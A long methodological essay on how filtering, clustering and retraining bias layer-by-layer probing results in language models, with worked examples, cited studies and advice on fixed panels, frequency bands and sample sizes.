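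The 2021 study offers two explanations. Frequent words tend to have more meanings, and the probes got 34% of words with more than ten senses wrong, compared with 4% of words with only one. The vectors of a frequent word are also more spread out, which makes them harder to separate from those of other words.

Li and Subramani's probes also had to identify words, and did better on the frequent ones. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text contains many training examples of a common word and few of a rare one, an advantage that the one-example design removes. The studies also differed in the layers they used and in whether they counted "walk" and "walked" as the same word, so these differences may have affected the results too. Still, the comparison suggests that the direction of a selection effect can depend on how the researcher trains the probe.

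### Retraining the probe on the retained items

So far, one probe has scored every item. In practice, a researcher may filter the items first and train a new probe on whatever is left. The total change in error then has two parts:

total change = (old probe's error on retained items − old probe's error on all items) + (new probe's error on retained items − old probe's error on retained items)

The covariance formula gives the first part, which comes from the changed mix of items. The second part comes from retraining and can arise because the probe has fewer classes to tell apart or more training examples for each remaining class.

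Fewer classes make the task easier because a new probe trained on the remaining classes can't assign an item to a missing one. In the retention table above, the deep layer keeps 9 of the 12 classes. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would be wrong 91.7% of the time with 12 classes and 88.9% with nine. A trained probe benefits only on items that the old probe assigned to one of the missing classes. Suppose the old probe made 40 errors on the 800 common words, 10 of them by choosing a missing class, and the new probe gets half of those 10 right. The error falls from 5% to 4.4%, although the words and their vectors are the same.

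In the 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues also built probes with 5,000 classes and found that they performed worse than those with 1,000, though the larger probes needed more training examples. Li and Subramani found that accuracy fell with depth for base forms but not for inflection, and they acknowledge that part of this difference might arise because there are far more base forms than inflections.

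A researcher can isolate the effect of fewer classes by keeping the old probe and ignoring its scores for the missing classes. Marquardt and colleagues did something similar when they rescored their decoders, without retraining them, on fixed lists of 50 words. With 50 candidates, random guessing puts the right word in the top ten 20% of the time, so a raw score on such a list can't be compared directly with one on an open vocabulary.

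Removing classes gives the remaining ones more training examples if the researcher keeps the training set the same size. With 12,000 items divided equally among the classes, going from 12 classes to nine raises the number of examples per class from 1,000 to 1,333. If she deletes the items in the missing classes without replacing them, the other classes still have 1,000 each. Deleting items can even raise the error on those that remain, because rare nouns may help a probe learn what nouns have in common.

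There is less evidence on this channel. Li and Subramani attribute the poor results for pronouns and prepositions to a shortage of training examples, but their test contained only one pronoun and one preposition. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* repeated its comparison of seen and unseen words with different numbers of training sentences. That design can show how much of the gain from extra examples comes from memorising particular words, but it cannot cover the rarest words because they do not appear in the sampled sentences.

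### The same formula in tests of written reasoning

Researchers who study the written reasoning of language models face a similar selection problem. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. One test of faithfulness is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some studies run such tests only on questions the model originally answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) asked how much this restriction changes the result.

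Their setting is different from layer-by-layer probing. They used no probes and compared no layers, and their filter depends on whether the model's answer was right rather than on frequency or cluster size. They also measured a success instead of an error. Let A be 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the change, and C be 1 if it answered the original question correctly. Their derivation is otherwise the one above:

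E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

To measure both sides, Pan and Pan needed to know A even for questions the model originally got wrong, so they used arithmetic problems made of linked steps. A program could replace one intermediate value and compute the correct new answer. They gave 1,000 problems to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model was right both before and after the change in 299 cases, only before it in 216, only after it in 208, and neither time in 277.

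Among all 1,000 problems, the model succeeded after the change in 507, or 50.7%. Among the 515 that it had originally answered correctly, it succeeded in 299, or 58.1%, which is 7.4 percentage points higher. The formula gives the same difference. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. The experiment measured the size of the covariance for these models and problems. It could not have refuted the formula, which is an identity.

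| Model | Problems | Originally correct (%) | Success on all problems (%) | Success on originally correct problems (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

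All four differences are positive, but the intervals for two of the models include zero. Pan and Pan also tested two models on problems easy enough that every valid answer was correct, so the filter removed nothing and the difference had to be zero.

The main analysis counted GLM-5.3's 72 missing or unreadable replies as failures. Excluding them reduced the difference slightly, from 7.36 to 7.14 points.

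Part of the difference arose because the filter favoured easy problems. Problems with a single step that could be changed made up 11.5% of the whole set but 16.7% of those GLM-5.3 originally answered correctly, and the model succeeded after the change in 92% of them. To measure this part, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by D, the number of such steps, and split the covariance:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

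The first term measures differences between groups, and the second measures selection within each group. For GLM-5.3, differences between groups accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points and selection within groups for 4.2. The split depends on the choice of D. Grouping the same problems by how far the change moved the correct answer reduced the between-group share from 43% to 27%.

Pan and Pan also proved that such a filter can reverse the ranking of two models. In one constructed case, the models' true success rates are 45% and 70%, but their rates on only the problems originally answered correctly are 50% and 31%. The case requires a model that often reaches the right answer by a shortcut instead of through its written reasoning, and Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main experiments.

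Probing studies can use the same split, with frequency bands as the groups. In the three-group example, each layer keeps or drops whole groups, so all the covariance is between groups. A filter that keeps only large clusters may also favour the easier words within each band, such as those used in their most typical sense. Weighting the retained words by frequency would not correct this within-band bias.

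## Telling loss in the network from loss in the analysis

If a rare class has no cluster at a deep layer, the network may have moved the class's vectors so close to those of other classes that they are hard to tell apart. The missing cluster may also be an artefact of the analysis, because the clustering algorithm or a minimum cluster size can leave out vectors that are still distinct.

Both kinds of loss can occur at the same layer. In the example of 1,000 words, the measured error fell from 12% to 5% while the true error stayed at 12%. Suppose instead that the deep layers did blur the rare words, and that the probe got 60% of them wrong there instead of 40%. The true error would rise to 16%, but the measured error would still be 5%. The two cases produce the same curve, so the researcher has to examine the excluded items to tell them apart.

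### How attention can merge tokens

There are good theoretical reasons to expect some real merging. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers use self-attention: each token's vector moves towards a weighted average of transformed vectors from the same text, and tokens that match it closely get more weight. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, studied a simplified version in which tokens are points on a sphere and depth is time. Token i moves according to

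dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j w_ij x_j), where w_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

The product x_i·x_j measures how similar two tokens are, and β sets how strongly attention favours the most similar ones. P_i removes any movement that would take the token off the sphere.

Under this rule, each token moves towards the tokens it already resembles, which makes them more similar and strengthens the pull. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters. The clusters then merge in pairs, much more slowly, until all the tokens are at one point. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the stage with several clusters as long-lived and shows that how a network normalises its vectors affects how fast they contract.

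In their model, Geshkovski and colleagues replaced the learned matrices that transform the vectors with identity matrices, which leave the vectors unchanged. They used one attention mechanism per layer, where real networks have many in parallel, and treated depth as continuous. They also omitted the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which they describe as critically important in practice. As evidence that clustering also occurs outside the model, they ran one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge, a language model that applies the same layer repeatedly. More and more pairs of tokens became nearly identical up to the 24th and last layer, and the trend continued when they applied the layer 48 times.

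Even in this model, tokens that start at different points never coincide exactly at a finite depth. If two tokens were ever at the same point, they would have moved identically before then, so they must have started together. For real networks, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states. If so, "merged" has to mean that a stated kind of probe, or the rest of the network, can no longer separate two vectors, even though they differ.

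### Token clusters in trained and random networks

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong tested the theory on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT. The first post, *Part 1*, describes running eight texts and a string of repeated full stops through the networks and recording the vectors at every layer. For comparison, it includes versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights. One of its measures is the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction:

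| Network | Weights | Pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 layers (its normal depth) | trained | about 0% |
| ALBERT-base, run for up to 48 layers | trained | about 100% |
| ALBERT-base | random | 100% by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, run for up to 48 layers | trained | below 30% |
| GPT-2 Small | trained | up to 87–97% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | trained | 1–16% |
| GPT-2 Large | random | about 75% |

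In both networks that were also tested with random weights, tokens drew together faster with the random weights than with the trained ones. The post concludes that the architecture causes collapse and that training resists it. If tokens only attracted one another, a certain sum over all pairwise similarities would have to rise at every layer. That sum fell at least once in every trained network on every text, so something in the trained layers pushes tokens apart, which supports the post's conclusion. ALBERT-base collapsed completely only when it ran well past the depth it was trained for, so its normal layers give little support to the idea that small clusters vanish because all the tokens merge.

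HDBSCAN also left about half of the tokens in GPT-2 Large unclustered, even though it accepted clusters of just two tokens. From about layer 7 onward in the trained network, these unclustered tokens received almost 90% of the attention, possibly because one special token attracted most of it. A study that scored only clustered tokens would therefore leave out some of the tokens that the network uses most.

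### What the excluded layers leave unknown

The experiments exclude some layers as well as some tokens. The criterion for layers is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a layer's vectors use. To calculate it, one divides the singular values of the matrix of vectors (the spread along each independent direction) by their total to get shares p, then computes exp(−Σ p log p). The result is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and it equals the number of directions if the spread is equal along all of them.

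*Part 1* omits three measures where effective rank falls below 2. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between items at two layers and equals 1 if the patterns match. The second is the share of tokens that keep the same nearest neighbour from one layer to the next, and the third identifies the pairs of tokens that moved apart. Omitting them is justified because, when all the vectors nearly coincide, rounding errors determine which neighbour is nearest, and CKA approaches 1 whatever happened between the layers.

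But merging seems most advanced in the excluded layers. The post's finding that clusters persist from layer to layer therefore applies only to layers that had not collapsed, and it is unknown whether small groups remain distinct during a collapse. Effective rank fell to about 1.4 in ALBERT-base and 1.6 in GPT-2 Small, so the post excludes layers from both, but it excludes none from ALBERT-xlarge, where effective rank stayed above 55. When the post follows clusters across layers, it also leaves out tokens that HDBSCAN labels as noise, so a token can drop out of the comparison even if its vector hardly changed.

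A low effective rank doesn't prove that the tokens have merged. *Part 1* calculates it from the raw vectors, before normalising their lengths, so a single very long vector can dominate the result. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the vector for the token that marks the start of a text can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and proved that this creates one dominant singular value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the growth to one layer, after which the first token's vector is almost the same for every input.

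For example, suppose a layer has 500 token vectors, all at right angles to one another, so that they are as distinct as possible. If the first has length 10,000 and the other 499 have length 1, the effective rank is 1.6, and the rule would exclude the layer. Without the first token, the effective rank is 499. A researcher who uses a rule like this should therefore apply it both with and without the first token.

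Cosine similarity ignores length, so the high figure for GPT-2 Small shows that its tokens point in similar directions. But they may do so only because they share a large common component. Suppose every vector is the sum of one shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Every pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the average vector removes the shared part and leaves the individual parts, which a linear probe can use. High similarity is a reason to suspect real merging, but only a test with labels can show whether a property has become unreadable.

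### When rare classes become indistinguishable

In image classifiers, merging can be part of a good solution. When a classifier trains for long enough on classes of equal size, the last-layer vectors of each class move towards the class average, and the averages spread out at equal angles to each other. Researchers call this neural collapse. It destroys differences within a class but makes the classes very easy to separate.

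Unequal class sizes can produce a harmful kind of merging. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem by treating the last layer's vectors as free variables, subject to a limit on their average size. It considers several large classes with n_A training examples each and several small ones with n_B each, and varies the ratio R = n_A / n_B. As R rises, the classifier's weight vectors for the small classes move closer together, and at a finite threshold they become identical. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability, whatever the input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

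It happens because the large classes contribute most of the training loss. When the size of the weights is limited, using them to separate the large classes reduces the loss most. The threshold is lower when the limit is tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). It is also lower when there are fewer small classes.

Fang and colleagues checked the prediction in real networks. They trained two kinds of image classifier on two ten-class datasets, making three, five or seven of the classes large. In each case, the angles between the small classes' weight vectors fell to zero once R was large enough. At R = 1,000, when the small classes had five or six training images each, test performance on them got worse.

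Their proof covered only the limit as R grows without bound, and later work found explicit thresholds. According to *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023), collapse is certain in a similar simplified model if

λ > √n_B / N

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large values and N is the total number of training examples. If N stays the same, a class with a quarter as many examples collapses at half the penalty. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives a threshold for each class and shows that too strong a penalty makes all classes collapse, including the large ones. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse can also occur in contrastive learning, which trains a network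 to place matching examples close together instead of predicting a label.

These results concern the network's final layers. If the final classifier has identical weights for two rare classes, its output can't separate them, but their vectors might still differ slightly in the last layer of a real network, and more clearly in earlier layers. A probe replaces the classifier's weights with its own, so it may recover a distinction that is missing from the network's output.

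### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and some tokens are far more common than others. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, far more than the 1,024 dimensions of the widest model, so the class averages can't all be at equal angles to one another. The correct next token is also often uncertain. More than half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those.

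Despite this, Wu and Papyan found that as models grew and trained for longer, the vectors preceding the same next token became less spread out relative to the distances between classes. Abrahao (2026) disputes this kind of evidence in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. Wu and Papyan's measure divides by an extra power of the distance between class averages, and Abrahao reports that a measure of that type produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the 2026 paper.

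Abrahao instead split the variance of the vectors near the top of 14 language models into shares. Differences between contexts that precede the same token accounted for 79–91% in all but one model. This share would be close to zero if the models had fully collapsed. Differences between tokens in the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between ten broad categories usually made up 4–12%.

The paper also proves that full collapse is impossible when context matters, at least for a category with two tokens. The spread of the category's vectors, D, must satisfy

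D ≥ 16q(1 − q) × I / M²

where q is the average probability of the first token, I is the amount of information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and M is the maximum length of the difference between their output weights. If the vectors were all identical, the model would have to make the same prediction in every context.

This guarantee is much weaker for rare tokens. If the two tokens are equally common, I can reach 0.69 and the minimum spread can reach 2.8/M². If one appears 1% of the time, I is at most 0.056 and the minimum spread is at most 0.009/M², about 300 times smaller. A rare token could therefore lose nearly all its separation without violating the bound.

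The measurements don't show what happens to rare tokens either. Abrahao included only tokens that occurred at least 50 times as the next token, which left about 500 to 560 tokens per model in the smaller text sample. A larger sample raised this to more than 24,000, and the shares barely changed. But each token is weighted by its frequency, so the shares would barely change even if the rarest of those tokens had merged completely. Detecting minority collapse in a language model would require separate results for each frequency band.

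### Features that take up little variance

An analysis can also miss information even when every item is still present. Many methods, including clustering, respond mainly to the directions in which vectors vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed that a network can rely fully on a property that accounts for very little of the variance in its representations.

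Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs to answer two questions. The easy one was whether a particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each answer had its own output, so both properties mattered equally for the task, and the network learned to answer both perfectly on new examples. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the easy property nevertheless explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

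Researchers often simplify vectors by keeping only the first few principal components, the directions with the most variance. With two components, the network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four to beat chance. A plot of the first two components showed two clear clusters, which matched the two values of the easy property and were unrelated to the hard one. Someone who studied only those clusters would wrongly conclude that the layer had lost the hard property.

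CKA can miss such a property too. If a layer's vectors contained only two uncorrelated properties, one with ten times the variance of the other, and the next layer deleted only the weaker one, CKA between the two layers would still be 10/√101, or about 0.995. *Part 1* counts a run of layers as stable if CKA varies by less than about 2%, so it would miss this loss.

In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues compared properties present in 50% of the examples with equally difficult ones present in 10%. The network learned all of them perfectly, but the rare ones explained less variance. This is partly due to how variance is calculated. If having a property moves an item's vector by a distance d, and a share p of the items have it, the property contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. For the same d, a property that 10% of items have contributes 36% as much as one that half of them have.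 A property that one item in 1,000 has contributes only 0.4% as much, even though it moves the item's vector just as far.

The bias towards easy properties is common but not universal. In one set of image experiments, object shape accounted for the most variance in residual networks' representations, although colour was easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the bias reversed slightly with one combination of training methods. Researchers therefore can't safely assume which properties an analysis will miss.

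### Tests that separate the two kinds of loss

The most direct test is to probe the excluded items. The researcher saves the vectors of all items at every layer, including those the clustering later excludes. She fixes the labels before she looks at any clusters, because labels taken from the clusters would leave items outside every cluster unlabeled. She then trains a probe at each layer on examples from the whole target population and reports its error on the excluded items separately, using the same items at every layer.

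If the error on the excluded items is no higher at the deep layer than at earlier ones, the network has kept the information in a form the probe can use, and the loss happened in the analysis. A higher error is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too few rare examples to learn from, or the information may have taken a form that a linear probe can't use. To test whether the shortage of examples matters, the researcher can train another probe on common words, with only as many examples per class as the rare words have. If its error rises with depth in the same way, the shortage may be the cause. To test whether the information has changed form, she can try a slightly more flexible probe, with a control task to check that it isn't just memorising.

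The random-weight baseline is useful for clusters as well as probes, because clusters that also appear in an untrained network can't be evidence of learning. *Part 1* measured whether each attention mechanism in GPT-2 divides the tokens into groups that largely don't attend to one another. All of them seemed to, but so did all of those in a GPT-2 Large with random weights. A token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and that restriction alone produced the result, so *Part 1* does not count the groups as evidence of learning. ALBERT has no such restriction, and separate groups appeared in the trained network but not in the random one, so training must have created them.

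This comparison can't settle every case, because random networks do pull tokens together. If small clusters disappear in both the trained and the random network, the cause could be the architecture or the analysis. Probing the excluded items in both networks can help tell which. Another check is to run the clustering on random points with the same overall variances and correlations as the real vectors. When Abrahao did this with k-means, clusters in the random points came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real clusters' separation, on some measures where the real clusters had seemed hundreds of times better separated than random groupings. An algorithm that finds clusters in random points can also lose clusters for reasons unrelated to what the network represents.

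The network's output provides separate evidence. In minority collapse, two rare classes have the same output weights, so the difference between their scores is the same for every input. A researcher can test for this collapse by measuring how much the difference varies across inputs. Abrahao measured this variance in four language models to test the minimum-spread bound, using the most prominent pair of tokens in each category. The variance exceeded the minimum in all 286 pairs, typically by a factor of 21. Repeating the measurement with pairs of rare tokens would show whether the model still uses context to choose between them.

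If the output separates the excluded items correctly, the information got through the network, but may not have passed through the vector the researcher examined. In a transformer, later layers can collect it from other tokens. The researcher can check whether the network uses the information in that vector by changing the vector and watching the output. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average vector of items without a property from the average of items with it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This reversed the network's output for that property on every item. The output for the other property stayed the same, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard property's direction. Reversing the output took a smaller change for the hard property than for the easy one, as one would expect if the hard property accounts for less variance.

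If the output doesn't separate the items, the deep layer may still do so. A language model never has to name a word's part of speech, for example. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) found that contexts followed by the same set of next tokens collapse together, but only within a certain subspace, which leaves room for them to differ elsewhere. The probe and the output can therefore disagree, and the combination is informative:

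| Probe on excluded items at the deep layer | Network's output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as at earlier layers | Separates them | The analysis dropped items that the network still distinguishes |
| As accurate as at earlier layers | Does not separate them | The analysis dropped them; the layer keeps the information, but the output does not use it |
| Less accurate, even with a fair number of examples | Separates them | The probe is too weak, or the information travels through other tokens |
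| Less accurate, even with a fair number of examples | Does not separate them | The network has probably merged them |

Small samples limit how confidently a researcher can choose between these rows. With 200 rare words, a measured error of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the researcher can rule out a true error of 60% at the deep layer but not one of 45%.

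## Measuring the same items at every layer

A researcher can prevent most selection effects by choosing her items before she looks at any layer, then saving and scoring all their vectors at every layer. Survey researchers call such a fixed group a panel. A probe needs only vectors and labels, so words that a clustering algorithm leaves out can stay in the panel. In the example of 1,000 words, scoring the full panel gives the correct error of 12% at both layers.

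### What to fix in advance

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) built such a panel to compare layers in nine language models. They drew 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences and recorded the vectors at those positions in every layer. They kept the same clustering settings throughout, so differences between layers could not come from tuning.

The list of classes also has to stay the same across layers, because choosing among fewer classes is easier. A researcher can drop a class that is too small to study, or merge it with another, provided she decides this from the original counts and makes the same change at every layer.

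Each item should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Li and Subramani chose the probe's settings using separate validation items, which kept the test items out of that decision. If the same word occurs in both training and test items, a probe can benefit from memorising it. Splitting by word prevents this, but *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* points out that sentences chosen to avoid a very common word would not be typical of the language. It describes an alternative from earlier work that keeps all the training sentences but trains the probe on only some of their words, so that the other words count as unseen.

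A single split may be unrepresentative, so it helps to measure the whole curve on several. Marquardt and colleagues trained decoders for all 33 layers on each of five splits. Their simpler decoder did best at layer 1 in four splits and at layer 2 in the fifth, so the early peak did not depend on which text they held out.

### Following items instead of clusters

Clusters and features change from layer to layer, which makes them hard to follow through a network. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared the features of sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small. They counted a feature as passing through if its activity over 10 million tokens correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature at the next layer. By this strict standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the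 share rose to 80% in the later layers.

Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's vectors that its autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. For example, a feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts, while a related one at layer 4 responded specifically to evidence in court. A researcher who measured error on "the evidence feature" at both layers would be measuring it on different sets of tokens.

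Matching clusters by similarity doesn't fully solve this. When Specht and colleagues matched clusters between two training stages of the same model, some of the highest-scoring matches made little sense, such as "Name beginnings" paired with "Equality symbols".

For their main comparisons they avoided matching by looking at pairs of tokens. If P_ic is the degree to which token i belongs to cluster c, the similarity of tokens i and j at one layer is

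s_ij = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|

The alignment of two layers is 1 minus the average absolute difference between their values of s_ij over all pairs. Two layers score 1 if they group the tokens identically, even if the cluster labels differ.

This formula gives two tokens with no membership in any cluster an s_ij of 1, the same as two tokens in one cluster, however far apart their vectors are. This is a problem when many tokens are unclustered. HDBSCAN clustered about 65% of the tokens in the early layers and 40% in the later ones. If the other 60% had no membership at all, 36% of the pairs in a late layer would consist of two unclustered tokens. Interpreting the alignment score therefore requires knowing the share of clustered tokens, which Specht and colleagues report for each layer.

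A study that measures accuracy through clusters should likewise count unclustered items as an outcome. Suppose that at an early layer 60% of items are in a cluster of the right class, 5% are in a cluster of the wrong class and 35% are in no cluster, and that at a deep layer these shares are 38%, 2% and 60%. The error among clustered items falls from 7.7% to 5%, but the share of all items in a cluster of the right class also falls, from 60% to 38%. Reporting all three shares shows both changes.

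### Averages over items and over classes

Even with a complete panel, the error depends on how the researcher averages it. The three-group example can illustrate this if the groups contain different numbers of classes:

| Group | Classes | Share of items | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 60% | 0.05 |
| Middling | 30 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Rare | 60 | 10% | 0.50 |

The error averaged over items is still 0.14, but the error averaged over the 100 classes is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.365.

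The item average is the chance that the probe is wrong about an item drawn at random from the data, so it suits a study of how well a layer represents ordinary text. The class average is the chance of an error when a class is drawn at random first, and then an item from that class. It suits a study of how many of the distinctions between classes a layer preserves. The researcher should choose between the two averages before seeing the curves, because their curves can have different shapes.

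Missing items distort the class average more than the item average, as they do with BERT-Base's inflection errors. If only the common group remains at some layer, the item average is 9 percentage points too low and the class average is 31.5 points too low.

An error rate averaged over categories can depend on very few items. Li and Subramani tested linear probes for eight categories of inflection on 7,468 Russian words, of which only three were superlatives. With the multilingual model mT5, the probes got all three wrong at every layer. Their breakdown gives an error of 4.8% averaged over words and 18.8% averaged over categories. Without the superlatives, these figures are 4.7% and 7.2%. The three words therefore account for more than half of the category average, and getting one of them right would lower it by about 4 points.

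### A curve for each frequency band

Either average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that at a deep layer the error on common items doubles to 0.10, while the error on rare items falls to 0.20. The item average is still 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.14, so its curve is flat. The class average falls from 0.365 to 0.19, which looks like a general improvement. Separate curves for the three groups show that the probe got worse on common items and better on rare ones.

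Separate curves also make missing items easier to notice. If a layer loses all its rare items, the curve for that band has a gap, whereas an average would only change in value. Readers can reweight the bands to match a different population. Bands don't remove the selection within them, so each band's retention rate still matters.

Marquardt and colleagues show that a pooled curve can conceal large differences between frequent and rare words. With their more complex decoder, performance on all words peaked at layer 2, as did performance on frequent words. At layer 0, performance on rare words was only about a third as far above chance as performance on frequent words. By layer 21, it was 80% as far above chance as performance on frequent words. They compared each frequency band with its own chance level, which is necessary because guessing may succeed more often in one band than in another.

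The effect of frequency can also reverse with depth or with the type of network. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) measured how much the vectors of tokens in different frequency groups changed between neighbouring layers. In translation models and in models that predict the next word, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones. In models that fill in masked words, rare tokens changed more near the top, where the network has to recover the word's identity.

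Researchers should set the band boundaries in advance. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) divided its test words into four bands by their counts in a Wikipedia corpus, with cut-offs at 3,000, 300 and 3. Every model's accuracy fell from each band to the next. The paper's own models improved little on BERT for the most frequent words, but in the next band one of them scored 35.7% on one dataset, compared with BERT's 25.2%. An overall score dominated by frequent words would have understated that gain.

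### How many items a comparison needs

A panel makes differences between layers easier to detect, because the same words are hard or easy at both. Suppose the probes get 120 of 1,000 words wrong at one layer and 100 wrong at another. If these were two separate samples of words, the 95% margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 2.7 points, so it could be chance. But suppose the words are the same, with 80 wrong at both layers, 40 only at the first and 20 only at the second. McNemar's test uses only the words on which the layers disagree:

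χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The margin of error on the difference shrinks to 1.5 points.

A panel also requires a smaller sample. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 1,200 words with a panel, compared with about 3,800 per layer with separate samples. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and can allow for questions that are hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question, with wider margins of error when questions come in related groups. In a probing study, repeated occurrences of one word form such a group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this approach to more than two models. The same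 method could compare 24 layers on one panel by treating layers as models and words as questions.

These calculations apply to each band separately, and the rare classes usually limit precision. If the three-group example has 6,000 test items, each common class has 360, each middling class 60 and each rare class 10. The margin of error for a single rare class is then about 31 points, so a separate curve for each rare class would be mostly noise. Pooling all 60 rare classes reduces the margin to 4 points.

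Cutting every class to the size of the smallest is more useful in the training set than in the test set. In training, it stops the probe from learning common classes better just because it sees more examples of them. In the test set, it would discard 5,000 of the 6,000 items, which would increase the margin for common items from 0.7 to 4.3 points without improving the margin for rare ones. The researcher can instead keep all the test items and report them by band.

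Cutting the training data could also hide most of a real difference between models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compared BERT with an older model, InferSent, on classifying sentences into six length classes. They kept the classes balanced and varied the number of training sentences. The average difference in accuracy was 6.5 points with 768 sentences and 19.6 points with 49,152. Running the probes at several training sizes would show whether the ranking of layers depends on the size.

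Zhu and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how much data a comparison needs. The researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the accuracies R₁ and R₂ of the two probes. She then looks for a training set large enough that each probe should be within half of that difference of the best accuracy it could reach with unlimited data. A standard result from learning theory gives

n = 8 ln(2|F| / δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

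where n is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of different probes that the computer could represent, and δ is the accepted risk of failure, which they set at one in 100 million. Finally, she simulates repeated tests to check that McNemar's test would detect the difference at least 80% of the time.

For a probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, a difference of 13 points requires about 22,000 training examples, and a difference of 2 points requires nearly a million, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. The estimate is therefore unstable when the difference is small. In one comparison of BERT with an older set of word vectors, the recommended number was about 304,000 after one pilot study and 4.6 million after a larger one.

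Zhu and colleagues also miscalculate |F|. The probe has 769 adjustable numbers, each with 2³² possible values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ combinations rather than the 2³² × 769 they use. With the correct figure, the 13-point difference would require about 7.9 million examples, so the recommended sizes do not carry the guarantee that the theory is supposed to provide.

The stronger evidence for the method comes from experiments. When there was a real difference, the recommended sizes were large enough to detect it at least 80% of the time, and usually much larger than necessary. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text, the method recommended between 17,000 and 50,000 training examples, but 1,024 were enough. For *OOD-Probe* (2022), the method recommended 230,000 to 270,000 examples, but the accuracy of most of the probes levelled off with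 far fewer. Enlarging the dataset in steps and checking the statistical power at each one is therefore more practical, as Zhu and colleagues also suggest.

Their method requires both probes to have the same task and test items. If one layer has lost some of its classes, the comparison no longer meets that condition.

### Keeping only the items that survive everywhere

When a full panel is impossible, for instance because the study is about the clusters themselves, the researcher can keep only the items that pass the filter at every layer. This makes the layers comparable, since each has the same items, but the conclusion then applies only to those items.

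In the three-group example, only common items remain in the sample at all three layers. Their error is 0.05 at every layer, so the curve is correctly flat. But the curve includes only 60% of the items and 10 of the 100 classes, and would not show any change in the rest.

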